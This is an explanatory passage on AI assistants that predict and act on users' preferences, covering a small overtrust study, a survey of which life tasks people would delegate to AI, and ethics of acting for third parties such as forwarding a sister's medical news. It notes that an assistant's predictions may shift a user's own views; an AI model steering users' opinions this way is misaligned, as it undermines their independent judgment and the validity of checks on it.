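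Twelve people are too few to show how common such overtrust is. Fell also cautions that people have no settled views on unfamiliar subjects like these, so their later answers are not a fixed standard either. But the study exposes a weakness in using mismatches to measure a predictor. If Ruth's answers match the predictions more often each month, the predictor may have learned her views, or its predictions may have changed them. Hiding each prediction until she has answered would reduce this influence, but wouldn't eliminate it if she had already absorbed the assistant's view of similar cases.

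### Decisions people want to keep

People also differ in which decisions they would hand over to an AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Participants considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and rated how much of each task an AI should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

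| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% |
| Learning | 2.26 | 9.7% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 18.3% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 31.8% |

Across all areas, only 15% of answers favoured handing over the entire task. Trust in the AI was closely associated with wanting it to do more. People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do somewhat less, even after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust. Better predictions might increase trust, but they wouldn't address the concern about fulfilment. If Ruth likes choosing her sister's birthday present, an assistant that buys exactly the one she would have chosen still deprives her of the pleasure of choosing it.

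Those willing to involve AI also described how it should work. One wanted it to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues see a general wish for AI to do much of the work while people keep the final say. Their figures only partly support this. Respondents asked for help or collaboration in about two-thirds of the descriptions and asked the AI to do the task itself in nearly half, but they explicitly reserved approval, choice or a veto in only 8.8%. Some may have taken the final say for granted. Respondents were also judging imagined tasks, and most already viewed AI favourably.

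### When other people are affected

Ruth can give permission only for what is hers to decide. Even a perfect prediction that Ruth would let the assistant forward her sister's medical news to a cousin leaves out the sister, who has the most at stake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences and well-being of others. Most proposals limit what a user can authorise. Tallinn and Ngo note that governments will want AI systems to serve their users only within the law, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow an assistant to refuse a request to harm someone.

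*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) goes further and bases the standard on what the affected parties could agree to, so that no party imposes its view on the others. Working out such an agreement takes time and effort, so the AI would use simpler approximations when resources are short. For a shared calendar, a common rule of courtesy may be enough. For the medical news, the assistant could try to predict the sister's answer too, but it knows much less about her than about Ruth, and she has never agreed to let it speak for her, so it should ask her or leave the message unsent.
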